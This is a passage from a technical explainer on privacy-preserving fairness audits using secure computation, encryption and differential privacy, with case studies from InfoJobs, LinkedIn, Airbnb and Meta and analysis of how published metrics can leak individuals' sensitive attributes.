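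The dummy values for people who declined do not affect a group's hiring rate, because those people match no group. But the published formula understates a group's share of the applicant pool if it counts them among the N candidates it divides by. If 40% of the pool are women and half the applicants decline at random, the formula gives 20% unless N excludes the people who declined.

### The law behind the third party

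The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The project's lawyers considered explicit consent the only exception that might cover monitoring a hiring system already in use. Consent must be freely given, but an applicant who wants the job may not feel free to refuse the employer.

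The lawyers propose that a third party, not the employer, ask applicants for their data. They list several elements that support valid consent: the third party is independent of the employer, the employer plays no part in collecting the data, applicants already know the outcome of their application, and sharing is voluntary and serves only fairness monitoring. Asking applicants after they know the outcome is hard to reconcile with the rest of the design, in which they reach the third party's page right after they apply and a dashboard tracks fairness while the offer is still open. If the third party waits until applicants have their results, the dashboard cannot detect bias before the company has made its decisions.

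The EU AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk and requires their providers, generally the developers, to monitor them after release. Its original Article 10(5) let those providers process sensitive data to detect bias, but only in data sets for training, validation and testing. An amendment was under negotiation when the researchers wrote their paper. In their reading, it would have extended the exception to more organisations but kept that limit.

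The final text is different. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deletes Article 10(5) and inserts an Article 4a. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The first paragraph of Article 4a keeps the old exception for providers of high-risk systems. The second covers deployers, the organisations that use such systems, and does not mention data sets. Read literally, the second paragraph allows an employer to process data on ethnicity without consent where this is strictly necessary to detect discrimination in the system's decisions.

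A narrower reading is also possible, because the regulation's preamble places the same limits on the extended exception as on the old one. The EU's data protection authorities had recommended in January 2026 that lawmakers clearly limit the exception's scope, according to the National Law Review.

Article 4a also requires that the data are not "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". The article does not specify whether a secret share, which reveals nothing by itself, counts as sensitive data, so it is unclear whether sending one to another organisation breaks this rule. An employer that relied on the new exception could collect the data itself, under state-of-the-art privacy protection, without needing a third party to obtain consent. It would still need a second organisation if no single organisation is to hold the labels. For now, consent given to a third party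 remains the route that does not depend on how courts read Article 4a.

The amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm A&O Shearman reported that both EU institutions supported 2 December 2027 during the negotiations as the date for stand-alone systems, which include hiring tools.

### The test on 1.78 million applications

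The team tried the system on InfoJobs' records from January to June 2024, which included 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates to 8,429 job offers. The monitoring pipeline took about 46 minutes on a cluster of 1 to 12 workers, with at most 48 processor cores and 192 gigabytes of memory.

The test used candidates' real data but covered only two attributes, age and gender, which candidates can choose to enter on the platform. Neither is in the GDPR's specially protected categories. The team sorted ages into three bands (under 27, 27 to 37, and over 37). It left out attributes such as ethnicity because they would have required new data collection and stricter legal safeguards, which would probably have reduced the test to a small pilot.

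No independent third party took part either. InfoJobs played both roles and stored the two sets of shares separately. The test therefore kept nothing secret from InfoJobs, which already had the labels. According to WIDE+'s *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (2025), Anna Via, the company's head of artificial intelligence, presented the dashboard as one of two demonstrators; the other changes the order in which candidates appear.

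The 46 minutes cover the entire pipeline, and the team reported neither a separate time for the secure computation nor the amount of data exchanged. Between two real organisations, exchanging messages could take much of the time. With five groups (two genders and three age bands), the organisations would need about 3.4 million equality tests even if they tested each candidate only once per group and reused the results for every application. Running many tests in one batch saves waiting time but does not reduce the amount of data. The result does show that a company can fit the calculations into its existing systems. This took one data scientist about five months, with some help, and most of that time went into data pipelines and the dashboard.

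A separate experiment on synthetic applicants showed that MPC agrees closely with ordinary computation. The researchers generated pools of 10 to 10,000 candidates, made 43% of them women and 13% elderly, and built in penalties for both groups. They then computed each metric with and without MPC, in five trials per pool size. The results differed by about 10⁻⁹ on average because the MPC arithmetic keeps a fixed number of digits. This is good evidence that the code evaluates the formulas correctly.

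The formulas may not measure the right thing, especially for equal opportunity, which compares only qualified candidates. InfoJobs' staff considered it unfeasible to judge by hand who was qualified across so many offers, and saw no alternative to using the platform's matching scores. If those scores undervalue women, the comparison leaves out some qualified women and can show equal rates despite this bias.

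### Exact results and small job offers

If both organisations are semi-honest and do not collude, each learns nothing about the other's inputs beyond what it can infer from its own inputs and the published metrics. This guarantee does not cover a company that enters false hiring decisions.

FINDHR has published the monitoring code as part of an open-source package. The code builds on MPyC, a Python library that withstands semi-honest adversaries only if they control fewer than half of the parties. With two parties, MPyC cannot tolerate even one corrupt party, so the library alone would protect neither organisation's data from the other. A deployment needs a third computing party or a protocol designed for two parties.

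Even with suitable software, the metrics can reveal a person's group because the system publishes them without noise. The dashboard shows results for individual job offers and tracks them as applications arrive, so a viewer could subtract one audit from the next. In the paper's illustration, women make up 39.39% of the applicants for an offer, which would match 13 women among 33 applicants.

If one more person applies, the percentage of women rises if that person is a woman and falls if they are a man. If they decline to give their gender and the system leaves such people out of the denominator, the percentage stays at 39.39%. The unchanged percentage reveals the refusal, even though the dummy share hides it in the stored data. InfoJobs already knows its candidates' gender, but the same arithmetic would apply to ethnicity.

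For some metrics, a single release reveals a label. If a company fills a position with one person, the hiring rate is above zero only for that person's group. The company knows whom it hired, so it learns that person's group. If the rate is zero for every group, the company learns that the new employee declined to answer.

The dashboard also reports exposure, which reveals still more. Exposure is a group's share of the attention that recruiters give to a ranked list, with higher positions weighted more heavily. A common weight is 1/log₂(rank + 1), which gives 1, 0.63 and 0.5 for the first three places. If three people apply and only the third belongs to group B, the group's exposure is 0.5/2.13, or 23%. The company knows the ranking and the weights, so it can work out that the third applicant is the group's only member, because no other set of members gives 23%. With ten applicants there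 are 1,024 possible sets, but a percentage with two decimal places usually matches only one.

The designers recommend minimum numbers of candidates, mainly to keep chance from dominating the metrics, which is a real problem for single offers. The average offer in the test had 211 applications, which gives a 95% margin of nearly 7 points around 39%. In the paper's illustration, the comparable averages are 43.30% for the whole platform and 35.09% for similar job titles, both within that margin.

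A minimum group size also gives some privacy. If the dashboard hides every group with fewer than ten applicants, nobody can learn from it that the only applicant from a minority failed. But the subtraction above still works, because the 13 women and 20 men both exceed the minimum. The rule also does not protect the single new employee, whose group may have fifty applicants and one hire. When a group first appears on the dashboard, the company can infer that the latest applicant belongs to it.

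The dashboard also publishes averages for whole companies. If these weight each offer by its number of applicants, a reader who knows the figures for all but one of a company's offers can calculate the hidden one. Such inferences are easier for intersectional groups because the groups are small. Two genders and three age bands divide 33 applicants into six groups, with an average of 5.5 members each.

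The designers chose MPC over differential privacy partly because noise makes results from small samples unreliable. But exact results from small samples also reveal the most about individuals. Adding noise inside the computation would limit what can be inferred about them. Without noise, publishing only platform-wide figures at long intervals would make such inferences much harder.

### Applicants who decline

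An applicant losing their connection does little harm in this protocol, because the third party creates both shares and anyone who closes the page counts as having declined. However, the protocol needs both organisations to keep their shares. If the third party loses its shares, the company is left with random numbers, and nobody can restore the deleted labels. A more common problem is that applicants refuse to take part.

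*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 833 job seekers in European countries and analyses the answers of 795. Participants first saw an explanation of MPC with pictures and had to answer three questions about it correctly to continue. In each of five tasks, they then chose between two versions of a monitoring scheme or rejected both. The versions differed in features such as the payment and the organisation storing the data. Afterwards, participants ranked the features and rated each option. The table gives some average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 (least acceptable) to 100 (most acceptable).

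| Feature | Option | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Research centre | 76.9 |
| | Non-profit organisation | 72.8 |
| | Specialised commercial company | 56.7 |
| Payment | None | 40.3 |
| | $1 gift card | 58.9 |
| | $5 gift card | 79.9 |
| Protection | Anonymisation and encryption | 76.2 |
| | The same, with the data split between parties | 86.5 |

Splitting the data and using a research centre as the third party both made the scheme more acceptable, but collecting less data did not. A scheme that used only demographic data scored 66.7, while one that also used hiring decisions and qualifications scored 75.3. He and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to share their data when they think it will make a difference.

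Participants' stated priorities differed from their choices. When they ranked the features directly, protection came first and payment last. In the choice tasks, payment had the most influence, with 23.6% of the total weight, followed by the place of storage with 20.3%. Protection had 15.1%.

These ratings do not predict how many applicants would take part, because the choices were hypothetical and a score of 76.9 does not mean that 77% of people would share their ethnicity. The participants had also signed up for a website that pays people to answer surveys, which may make them more responsive to payment than ordinary applicants. They rated a description in which no single party would have full access to their data, but in the InfoJobs protocol the third party reads each answer before splitting it, and an accurate consent form would have to include this.

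Payment might raise participation but could also change who takes part. The $5 gift card appealed more to men than to other participants (82.0 against 77.5) and more to people under 45 than to older ones (81.2 against 73.7). Non-white participants were more willing than white ones to accept a scheme with only anonymisation and encryption (80.2 against 73.6), so minorities are not always more reluctant. The sample included only eight non-binary people and seven aged 65 or over, too few to say much about either group.

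How an auditor can correct for refusals depends on their cause. The metrics would need no correction if people declined entirely at random, which *Co-designing for Compliance* considers nearly impossible. If willingness to share depends on something the company can observe, such as education, the organisations can give more weight to those who do share from groups that rarely do, as Morishita does for devices.

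Asking applicants for their group after they learn their result may create a dependence of this kind. Suppose a company hires 10% of applicants from group B and 15% from group A. If 80% of hired applicants disclose their group but only 40% of rejected ones do, the hiring rates among those who disclose are 18% for B and 26% for A, and the gap grows from 5 points to 8. The organisations can count inside the MPC how many hired and how many rejected applicants disclosed their group, without learning who they were. Weighting each hired person by 1/0.8 and each rejected person by 1/0.4 then returns the rates to 10% and 15%.

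Two other proposed corrections estimate the missing labels from an applicant's other data. One assigns the person to a group, and the other counts the person fractionally, for example as 0.7 of a member of group B. Both infer a fact the person declined to give, even if nobody sees the individual estimates. The paper warns that the models could leak sensitive information and that valid consent for training them may be difficult to obtain.

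None of these methods is reliable if willingness depends on group membership, for instance because rejected members of a minority distrust the process more than other rejected applicants. The researchers consider such a dependence quite likely, and the observed data cannot show how strong it is. They suggest reporting a range that covers every possible way of assigning the people who declined to groups.

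Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants disclose their group. Among them, the company hired 60 of 400 from group A and 20 of 200 from group B, a gap of 5 points. It also hired 40 of the 400 who declined to disclose. If those 40 all belong to group A and the other 360 to group B, group A is ahead by 19 points overall. If the groups are reversed, group B is ahead by 17. The true gap could lie anywhere between these figures, so the audit cannot show which group is at a disadvantage. If only 40 applicants had declined, with the same hiring rates, group A would be ahead by between 3 and 7 points.

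## Encryption and randomised answers together: LinkedIn's race and ethnicity measurements

LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, who answered a voluntary survey. Its researchers tried weighting those answers to represent everyone else. The results showed the right direction of bias but not its size, and each new model would have needed its own weights. The company now estimates the other members' groups from surname and location, and runs its audits through a protocol between two of its own teams. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, from June 2026, describes the current system. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) described its predecessor in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*.

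### Estimating race from a surname and a ZIP code

The estimation method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, comes from health research. It starts from a census table that shows how people with a given surname divide among six groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiple races. It then adjusts these shares for the person's ZIP code:

Pr(group | surname, ZIP) ∝ Pr(group | surname) × Pr(ZIP | group).

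Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and that one in 10,000 White Americans and four in 10,000 Black Americans live in a certain ZIP code. Multiplying each surname share by the matching ZIP code rate gives relative weights of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black, so someone with that surname in that ZIP code has a 73% chance of being Black. Location can outweigh the surname, as in Badrinarayanan and colleagues' mock estimates, where a Johnson in a Puerto Rican ZIP code has an 89% chance of being Hispanic.

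The formula assumes that surname and location are independent within each group, which is often false. For example, Asian Americans with the surname Kim are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown. The estimates are also less accurate for younger people, possibly because the census tables date from 2010.

LinkedIn does not assign anybody to a single group. Each member counts towards every group in proportion to the estimated probability, so the error rate for group j is

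Σ Pr(member is in j) × error / Σ Pr(member is in j).

This avoids labelling people but can make a disparity look much smaller. Suppose half the members belong to group A and half to group B, and a model wrongly rejects 20% of A and 10% of B. Based on surname and ZIP code, each member has an 80% chance of belonging to one group and a 20% chance of belonging to the other, and these probabilities are correct. If the errors depend only on a person's group, the formula gives wrongful rejection rates of 16.8% for A and 13.2% for B, which shrinks the gap from 10 percentage points to 3.6.

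LinkedIn's researchers acknowledge that uncertain estimates make disparities look smaller than they are. Airbnb's anti-discrimination team rejected the method as too inaccurate for measuring how often hosts accept guests of different races.

For members who answered the survey, LinkedIn uses their answer, with some randomisation, instead of an estimate. It also reduces any probability above 82.5% to just below that level and spreads the remainder over the other groups. This "clipping" is meant to prevent any member from getting a near-certain label and to make the self-reports harder to tell apart from the estimates.

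### An encrypted join

The testing team, which works on privacy and responsible AI, has a table of member IDs and race probabilities. The product team has a table of member IDs and the results of the model under test. An audit needs both tables, but neither team should see the other's.

In this example, the product team's model wrongly flagged one member, Diaz, and made no mistake about another, Dung. The testing team has turned both members' probabilities into whole-number weights out of 100. The weights are based on Badrinarayanan's mock estimates, with made-up values for the clipped ones.

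| | Hispanic weight | Asian weight | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diaz | 81 | 4 | 1 |
| Dung | 2 | 82 | 0 |

The join uses private set intersection, which lets two parties match the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. LinkedIn's version relies on commutative encryption, in which two parties each encrypt a value in turn and the result is the same whoever goes first. Raising a number to a secret power has this property. The example uses arithmetic modulo 23, whereas the real system uses points on an elliptic curve.

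1. The testing team hashes each member ID to a number, here 4 for Diaz and 9 for Dung. It raises both to its secret power, 3, which gives 18 and 16. It encrypts the race weights with an ordinary key, sends everything to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
2. The product team raises 18 and 16 to its own secret power, 5, which gives 3 and 6. It shuffles the rows and sends them back.
3. The product team also hashes its own member IDs, again to 4 and 9, and raises them to the power 5. It sends the results, 12 and 8, with the encrypted outcomes.
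4. The testing team raises 12 and 8 to the power 3 and gets 3 and 6. These match the numbers from step 2, so it can join each person's weights to the right encrypted outcome. It then deletes the numbers.

The testing team now decrypts the weights. It cannot read the outcomes, but it can still compute with them because the product team encrypted them with the Paillier cryptosystem, which is additively homomorphic. Multiplying two Paillier ciphertexts produces an encryption of the sum of their contents, and raising a ciphertext to the power 81 produces an encryption of 81 times its content.

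For the Hispanic group, the testing team therefore obtains an encryption of 81 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 81 without learning which member the model flagged. The team also encrypts the sum of the weights, 83. The product team decrypts both numbers and divides them to get an error rate of 81/83, or 98%. For the Asian group, the rate is 4/86, or 5%.

Paillier encryption supports addition and multiplication by a known number, but it cannot compare two encrypted values or divide one by another. The product team therefore makes comparisons, such as checking whether a score passed a threshold, before encrypting, and divides after decrypting.

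To tell a real disparity from chance, the testing team uses the bootstrap. It draws as many rows as the joined table contains, at random and with replacement, and computes the encrypted sums again. In the example, a draw may contain Diaz twice, Dung twice or one of each. The team typically repeats this 1,000 times. The product team then decrypts all the results and takes the middle 95% for each group as that group's confidence interval. LinkedIn counts a disparity as significant only when the groups' intervals do not all overlap.

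| | Testing team | Product team |
|---|---|---|
| Race weights | Readable with IDs at first, then without IDs in shuffled order | Encrypted |
| Outcomes | Encrypted | Readable with IDs |
| Number of matched members | Known | Not disclosed directly |
| Group rates and intervals | Encrypted | Readable |

Both teams belong to LinkedIn and run their jobs on the same computing cluster. If they pooled their keys and tables, they could link every race estimate to a member and an outcome. The protocol limits what either team can learn on its own, but members still have to trust the company as a whole.

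### What the shuffle and the mask fail to hide

A set of race weights can identify a member, so the LinkedIn researchers' claim that neither team can link a row to a member after the join seems too strong. An estimate depends only on surname, ZIP code and public tables, so the testing team can recompute it after deleting the original. Few members share both Diaz's surname and ZIP code, and a row with the same six weights points to one of them. The testing team could therefore learn whose records the product team had tested, though not the outcomes. Clipping obscures only the tenth of estimates whose largest probability exceeds the threshold. Keeping the weights encrypted throughout the calculation would prevent this, and Badrinarayanan and colleagues list it as future work.

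The product team also learns more than the design intends. Before sending the two encrypted sums, the testing team multiplies both by the same random integer, using a new one for each group. The integer cancels in the division, and LinkedIn's researchers say it keeps the product team from learning either sum.

Multiplying the sums by a random integer does not fully hide them from the product team. If the integer is 7, the team decrypts 567 and 581, and dividing both by their greatest common divisor, 7, gives the true sums, 81 and 83. For the Asian group, with the integer 5, the team decrypts 20 and 430. Dividing these by their greatest common divisor, 10, gives 2 and 43, half of the true sums, 4 and 86.

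An exact fraction in lowest terms determines both sums up to a common factor, which is usually small. Two large whole numbers chosen at random have no common factor greater than 1 about 61% of the time, and a greatest common divisor of 10 or less about 94% of the time. The paper does not discuss this weakness, which is an inference from the published protocol. Its appendix does not contain a remedy either. It describes adding an encryption of zero to each result, which changes the ciphertext but not the number inside it.

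A group's total weight can expose an individual when few members have a non-zero outcome, though it harms nobody when a million members contribute to it. Only Diaz was wrongly flagged in the example, so the numerator, 81, is Diaz's own Hispanic weight, and the product team knows whom its model flagged. This could happen in practice. In a sample calculation for a hypothetical model, LinkedIn's researchers found a false positive rate of about 0.12%, or roughly one person in a test on 800 members. The bootstrap's 1,000 draws also give the product team many different fractions from which to work out any common factor.

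The protocol as described does not check that outcomes are genuine, so a malicious product team could choose them to reveal members' weights. If it entered 1 as the outcome for Diaz and 1,000 for Dung, the Hispanic numerator would be 81 + 2,000 = 2,081, from which it could read both weights, 81 and 2. A Paillier plaintext with a 2048-bit modulus can hold about 600 decimal digits, enough to reveal the weights of dozens of members at once.

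The product team learns little about a member who did not answer the survey, since it could make the same estimate from the name and ZIP code. But if the member did answer, it may learn a fact it would not have guessed from the name. The testing team could prevent this by adding noise to the encrypted sums before sending them, which needs only the additions that the cryptosystem already supports.

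### Epsilon 4.5 on the self-reports

LinkedIn adds noise before the join, when the testing team applies randomised response to the survey answers with ε = 4.5. Since e^4.5 is about 90, a true answer stays unchanged with probability 90/(90 + 5), or 94.74%. It changes to each of the five other groups with probability 1.05%, or 5.26% in total.

Consider a group to which 1% of members belong. Somebody who sees a randomised report of that group should raise the probability of membership from 1% to

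(0.01 × 0.9474) / (0.01 × 0.9474 + 0.99 × 0.0105) ≈ 48%.

At ε = 1 the figure would be 2.7%. For a group that makes up 20% of members, a report at ε = 4.5 raises the probability to 96%.

The 48% also limits accuracy. After randomisation, more than half of the survey answers that name the 1% group come from people outside it, and their outcomes dilute the group's result. Badrinarayanan and colleagues left correcting for this to future work.

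LinkedIn's researchers acknowledge that a privacy budget of 4.5 is high for a standalone guarantee. Within one audit, they rely mostly on encryption, deletion and internal rules, and they use the noise to protect survey respondents across repeated audits. The noise is poorly suited to that purpose. LinkedIn computes the race data on demand for each audit and stores none of it, partly because it did not want a permanent table of deliberately false labels. Each audit therefore appears to draw fresh noise, so the budgets add up. If two randomised reports both place the same person in a group that makes up 1% of the population, the probability that the person belongs to that group rises from 1% to nearly 99%.

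Clipping only partly hides which rows are self-reports. It lowers every self-report from 100% to just below 82.5%, where a tenth of the surname estimates also end up. If 6% of all rows are self-reports, they make up about 39% of the rows just below the threshold.

The researchers claim that their system, which adds noise to the inputs, gives a stronger guarantee than Meta's, which adds noise to totals, because it protects each person's data before any computation. They are right about one kind of attacker, somebody who inspects the rows during the calculation. Noise on a published total doesn't protect against that attacker, but randomised self-reports stay randomised at every later stage. If the product team recovers a respondent's weights from an exact fraction, ε = 4.5 still limits what it can infer from one audit.

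The claim fails for most members when the adversary is someone reading the results. The noise protects only the survey answers of 6% of members. The surname estimates for the other 94% have no differential privacy, and neither do any members' outcomes. A reader can still subtract one audit from the next, and the exact ratios may reveal whether the model wrongly flagged a member added between the two. No amount of noise on the survey answers prevents this. Adding noise to both published sums could protect every member's group and outcome, and a privacy budget of 1 would limit leakage much more tightly than the budget of 4.5.

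The comparison is more even for survey respondents in a large audit. As in Apple's design, a reader who sees only a total over thousands of randomised answers sees the combined noise from all of them, so the effective protection of each answer is stronger than 4.5. It weakens towards 4.5 when only one respondent has a non-zero outcome.

LinkedIn collects people's true answers and its testing team then randomises them, so a breach of the survey database would expose the true answers in full. This is not local differential privacy in the strict sense, where people randomise their own answers.

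To prevent subtraction attacks, LinkedIn requires approval for each new measurement, sets a minimum number of records, and forbids repeating an audit with only a few entries changed. These rules help if people follow them, but a minimum number of records does not protect the only flagged member among thousands.

### What encryption adds to the cost

Neither paper reports how much data the teams exchange, but the parameters allow an estimate. A Paillier ciphertext is twice as long as its modulus, so a 2048-bit modulus gives ciphertexts of 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes. Encrypting a one-bit outcome therefore makes it about 4,000 times longer. With two encrypted columns, one for the numerator and one for the denominator, the product team sends about 1 GB per million members. Each encrypted ID a team sends adds only 32 bytes.

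The results are much smaller, at 12,000 ciphertexts or about 6 MB for a bootstrap with 1,000 draws and six groups. The main burden is computation, because a thousand draws from a million rows require about 12 billion additions on encrypted numbers. The testing team could avoid half of these additions by summing the denominators unencrypted, since it knows the weights. The draws are independent, so many machines can work on them at once.

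The only measured times come from the earlier version. On a cluster with 100 worker processes of two cores each, Badrinarayanan and colleagues matched and processed two tables of a million rows in about 8 minutes, and two tables of 20 million in under an hour. They did not describe a bootstrap, so an audit with confidence intervals may take considerably longer. The teams also exchanged files through LinkedIn's internal file system, whereas two separate companies would have to send the same gigabytes over a network.

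Engineers' time was a larger obstacle. LinkedIn's researchers found the protocol harder to test than to design, because many faults appeared only when both teams' programs ran together. Testing took at least ten times as much effort as it would for a comparable program run by one party.

Members do not have to be online, so lost phone connections cannot affect the sum. Both teams' jobs must finish, however, because each job keeps its keys only in memory. A crash would destroy the keys and make the encrypted tables useless, so the teams would have to start again. Members may still be missing because they opted out or because LinkedIn excludes everyone outside the United States and residents of some states with stricter privacy laws.

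### An accuracy check and two models in production

The researchers checked the encrypted arithmetic with their most complicated metric, the listwise outcome test, which compares neighbours in a ranked list. If members of group A who rank just above members of group B are less relevant on average, the ranking unfairly favours A. On 40,000 synthetic queries, the encrypted calculation matched the known true values to within 0.0003 for all nine pairs of neighbouring ranks.

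This confirms that encryption, decryption and the handling of negative numbers work. It is not evidence that the race estimates are accurate, because the researchers generated the race probabilities at random and independently of the outcomes. Every pair of groups therefore had the same true value at a given pair of ranks, so the test would not have detected a programming error that swapped two groups.

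In the first production audit, LinkedIn applied the same metric to a model that ranks members. LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared them with everyone else, because six separate groups would have left too few neighbouring pairs of each kind. The test found no significant unfairness in the top six ranks.

The second audit compared the quality of a model's recommendations to members across all six groups. It measured quality by normalised discounted cumulative gain, a standard metric that is higher when relevant items appear nearer the top. The groups' 96% confidence intervals overlapped, and LinkedIn classified the bias as low. Yet every group scored below 80% of the average for the model's full test data. Since the groups together make up the audited population, the audited members differed from the model's users as a whole. The researchers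 think the geographic exclusions are the most likely cause.

The audits could have missed real disparities. Requiring the groups' 95% intervals to be separate is stricter than an ordinary test of the difference. If two groups' estimates are independent and equally precise, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.9 times the standard error of either estimate, while the ordinary test needs 2.8. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the race estimates, which can shrink the measured gap to a fraction of the real one. The researchers published no scores or interval widths for the groups, so readers can't tell how large a disparity the audits could have missed.

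### Airbnb: perceived race and groups of similar guests

*Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes the different choices Airbnb made in Project Lighthouse. Discrimination by a host depends on how the host perceives a guest, so Airbnb measures perceived race. An outside partner labels each guest's perceived race based on their first name and profile photo.

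Airbnb protects the other data with k-anonymity, which requires at least k people to share each combination of values in the data. For example, with k = 2, if one guest has one acceptance and one rejection and another has one acceptance and two rejections, Airbnb records 1.5 rejections for both so that they are indistinguishable. It also removes outliers, such as a guest with eleven acceptances. Airbnb encrypts the names and photos so that only the partner can decrypt them, and discards the link between its user IDs and the random row numbers that the partner returns with the labels.

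If everybody in a group of similar guests has the same label, finding a guest's group reveals the label. Airbnb therefore changes one label in such a group at random, so that every group contains at least two races. Somebody who knows that a guest is in a group of four white guests and one Black guest can still be 80% confident that the guest is white. Basu and colleagues accepted this because they aimed to prevent anyone from learning labels with certainty on a large scale, and they decided against building on differential privacy for the same reason. In their simulations, anonymisation at k = 5 or 10 made the smallest effect that an experiment could reliably detect 0% to 20% larger, which a larger sample can offset.

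Airbnb later extended the system to other parts of its service. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) replaces custom simulations with scores from 0 to 1 for how well anonymisation preserves each column. In a five-guest example that includes the guests above, the anonymised acceptance column correlates perfectly with the original, but the correlation for the rejection column is only 0.58. Analysts can compute the scores before anyone labels a photo, so they can avoid collecting race data for an audit that would be too inaccurate to use.

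### Meta: noisy ad counts and a survey split among universities

Meta (2021) announced two separate methods, one based on surnames and ZIP codes and the other on a survey. LinkedIn's researchers describe Meta's ads system as relying on outside facilitators, but according to Meta's own documents, the facilitators are part of the survey method.

Meta developed the Variance Reduction System for ads under a 2022 settlement of a housing discrimination case, according to the US Justice Department's page on the case. An outside reviewer checked whether it met agreed targets, and the Justice Department announced court oversight until 27 June 2026. The system compares the people who see a housing ad with those the advertiser made eligible to see it. If the two groups differ by race or sex, it adjusts the ad's bids to narrow the gap.

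*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that estimates race in batches and adds noise to each batch's counts. It sets the sensitivity to 1, the effect of a single ad view, so the protection is record-level and weakens for a person who sees the same ad many times. The paper's description of the privacy mechanism gives no value of ε for the deployed system, so the strength of its protection cannot be compared with LinkedIn's ε of 4.5. Because the noise is added separately to each batch, its variance in the running total grows in proportion to the number of batches.

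Meta's survey is closer to the InfoJobs design. According to Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022), Instagram users in the United States could tell an outside survey company their race. The survey company saw each answer under a random identifier, without the user's account. It split the answers into secret shares for several facilitators, including Northeastern University, Texas Southern University and the University of Central Florida. Meta knew which account belonged to each identifier but did not see the answers. For an audit, Meta sent the facilitators encrypted model results, and they returned a noisy sum for the chosen group.

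Meta's arrangement separates identity from race more firmly than LinkedIn's, because the survey company and the facilitators are outside Meta. It also adds noise to the published sum, which LinkedIn leaves exact. But Meta depends on every facilitator staying available, because recovering an answer requires all of its shares. The survey company deletes the original answers within 30 days of the upload, so if one university lost its shares after that, Meta would have to run the survey again.

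## Servers that compute on shares and add the noise themselves: PrivFair and PrivFairFL

At InfoJobs, LinkedIn and Meta, the company runs its own model and supplies the results, so the audit depends on the company reporting them honestly. An outside auditor would prefer to run the model itself, but the company may refuse to share it because it is a trade secret, and the auditor may have no right to show the company its test data. MPC can keep both the model and the test data confidential.

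### Certifying a model that the regulator cannot see

*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) presents a protocol for a company and a regulator that do not collude. Each user's browser splits the user's group membership into two secret shares, one for the company and one for the regulator. To check a finished model, the regulator also receives users' other data, such as income, in readable form. Hiding this data as well would double the computation. The company enters the model's parameters, and both parties learn only whether the model passes.

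If the model passes, the protocol also computes its hash, a short fingerprint from which the regulator cannot recover the parameters. The hash protects against a company that certifies one model and then uses another. When a customer challenges a refused mortgage, the company has to enter its model again, and the protocol checks the hash and repeats the decision. A company that switched models gets caught only if somebody challenges a decision that the certified model would have made differently.

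On a laptop, a check took between 0.25 and 0.83 seconds for five datasets of 512 to 65,536 records. Training a fair model under MPC took between 1 and 111 minutes. These times exclude the time the parties spend preparing random numbers in advance.

The check is fast because it tests one quantity instead of every decision. A linear model gives each person a score and accepts people who score above zero. The protocol checks whether

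|average of (zᵢ − z̄) × scoreᵢ| ≤ c,

where zᵢ is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A, z̄ is the average of all the zᵢ, and c is the permitted limit. This is a stand-in for the 80% rule, and a company could exploit it. Dividing every parameter of the model by 1,000 divides the tested quantity by 1,000 too, but leaves every decision as it was. Kilbertus and colleagues noticed that one of their own training methods met the limit merely by shrinking the parameters. Counting the decisions would close this loophole, but then the two parties have to run the model on every person.

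### Running the model costs more than counting the outcomes

In *PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022), the company splits its model into shares, and the auditor does the same with its test data, including each person's group and true outcome. Two or three servers run the model on the shares, sort the predictions into the eight counts and divide these to get rates. The auditor receives only the rates, which in a sample run on credit decisions were 0.24 for men and 0.19 for women.

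The table gives the time for two audits: demographic parity for a simple credit model with 47 parameters, and equalized odds for a neural network that recognises seven emotions in pictures of faces. In every row the protocol tolerates one corrupt server.

| Servers | Corrupt server is | 200 credit records, 47 parameters | 56 images, 1.48 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Semi-honest | 3.3 s | 5,866 s |
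| 3 | Semi-honest | 1.4 s | 30 s |
| 2 | Malicious | 239 s | 42,745 s |
| 3 | Malicious | 6.4 s | 199 s |

The slowest audit took almost 12 hours, and all but 229 seconds of that was spent running the network. The network needs well over a million multiplications for a single image, while counting needs four per image for each of the seven emotions, or 1,568 in total, plus some equality tests.

Pentyala and colleagues expect the time to grow in proportion to the number of test cases. An audit of 5,600 images would then take about 50 minutes with three semi-honest servers, but 50 days with two servers, one of which may be malicious. In *Enhancing Privacy in AI*, a doctoral dissertation that covers both systems, Pentyala (2025) notes that the software has since become faster.

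PrivFair adds no noise to the rates. The rates reveal little to the auditor about the people in the test data, whose groups the auditor already knows, but they reveal more about the model. An auditor who submits 200 copies of one applicant gets back a rate of 0 or 1, which is the model's decision on that applicant. The servers cannot see that the rows are identical, so a minimum size for the test data would not prevent this. Many such audits would give the auditor unrestricted access to the model's answers, which Pentyala and colleagues warn can leak specific facts about its training data. The company would have to limit how many audits it accepts.

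### Why three servers are faster than two

With three servers, each value has three shares, and each server holds two of them. Suppose the servers have to multiply Ana's label, 1, by a count from her phone, 3. Arithmetic is modulo 10, as in the earlier example. The label splits into 4, 9 and 8, which sum to 21, and the count splits into 5, 6 and 2, which sum to 13.

| | Shares of the label | Shares of the count | Local calculation | Last digit |
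|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 4, 9 | 5, 6 | 4×5 + 4×6 + 9×5 = 89 | 9 |
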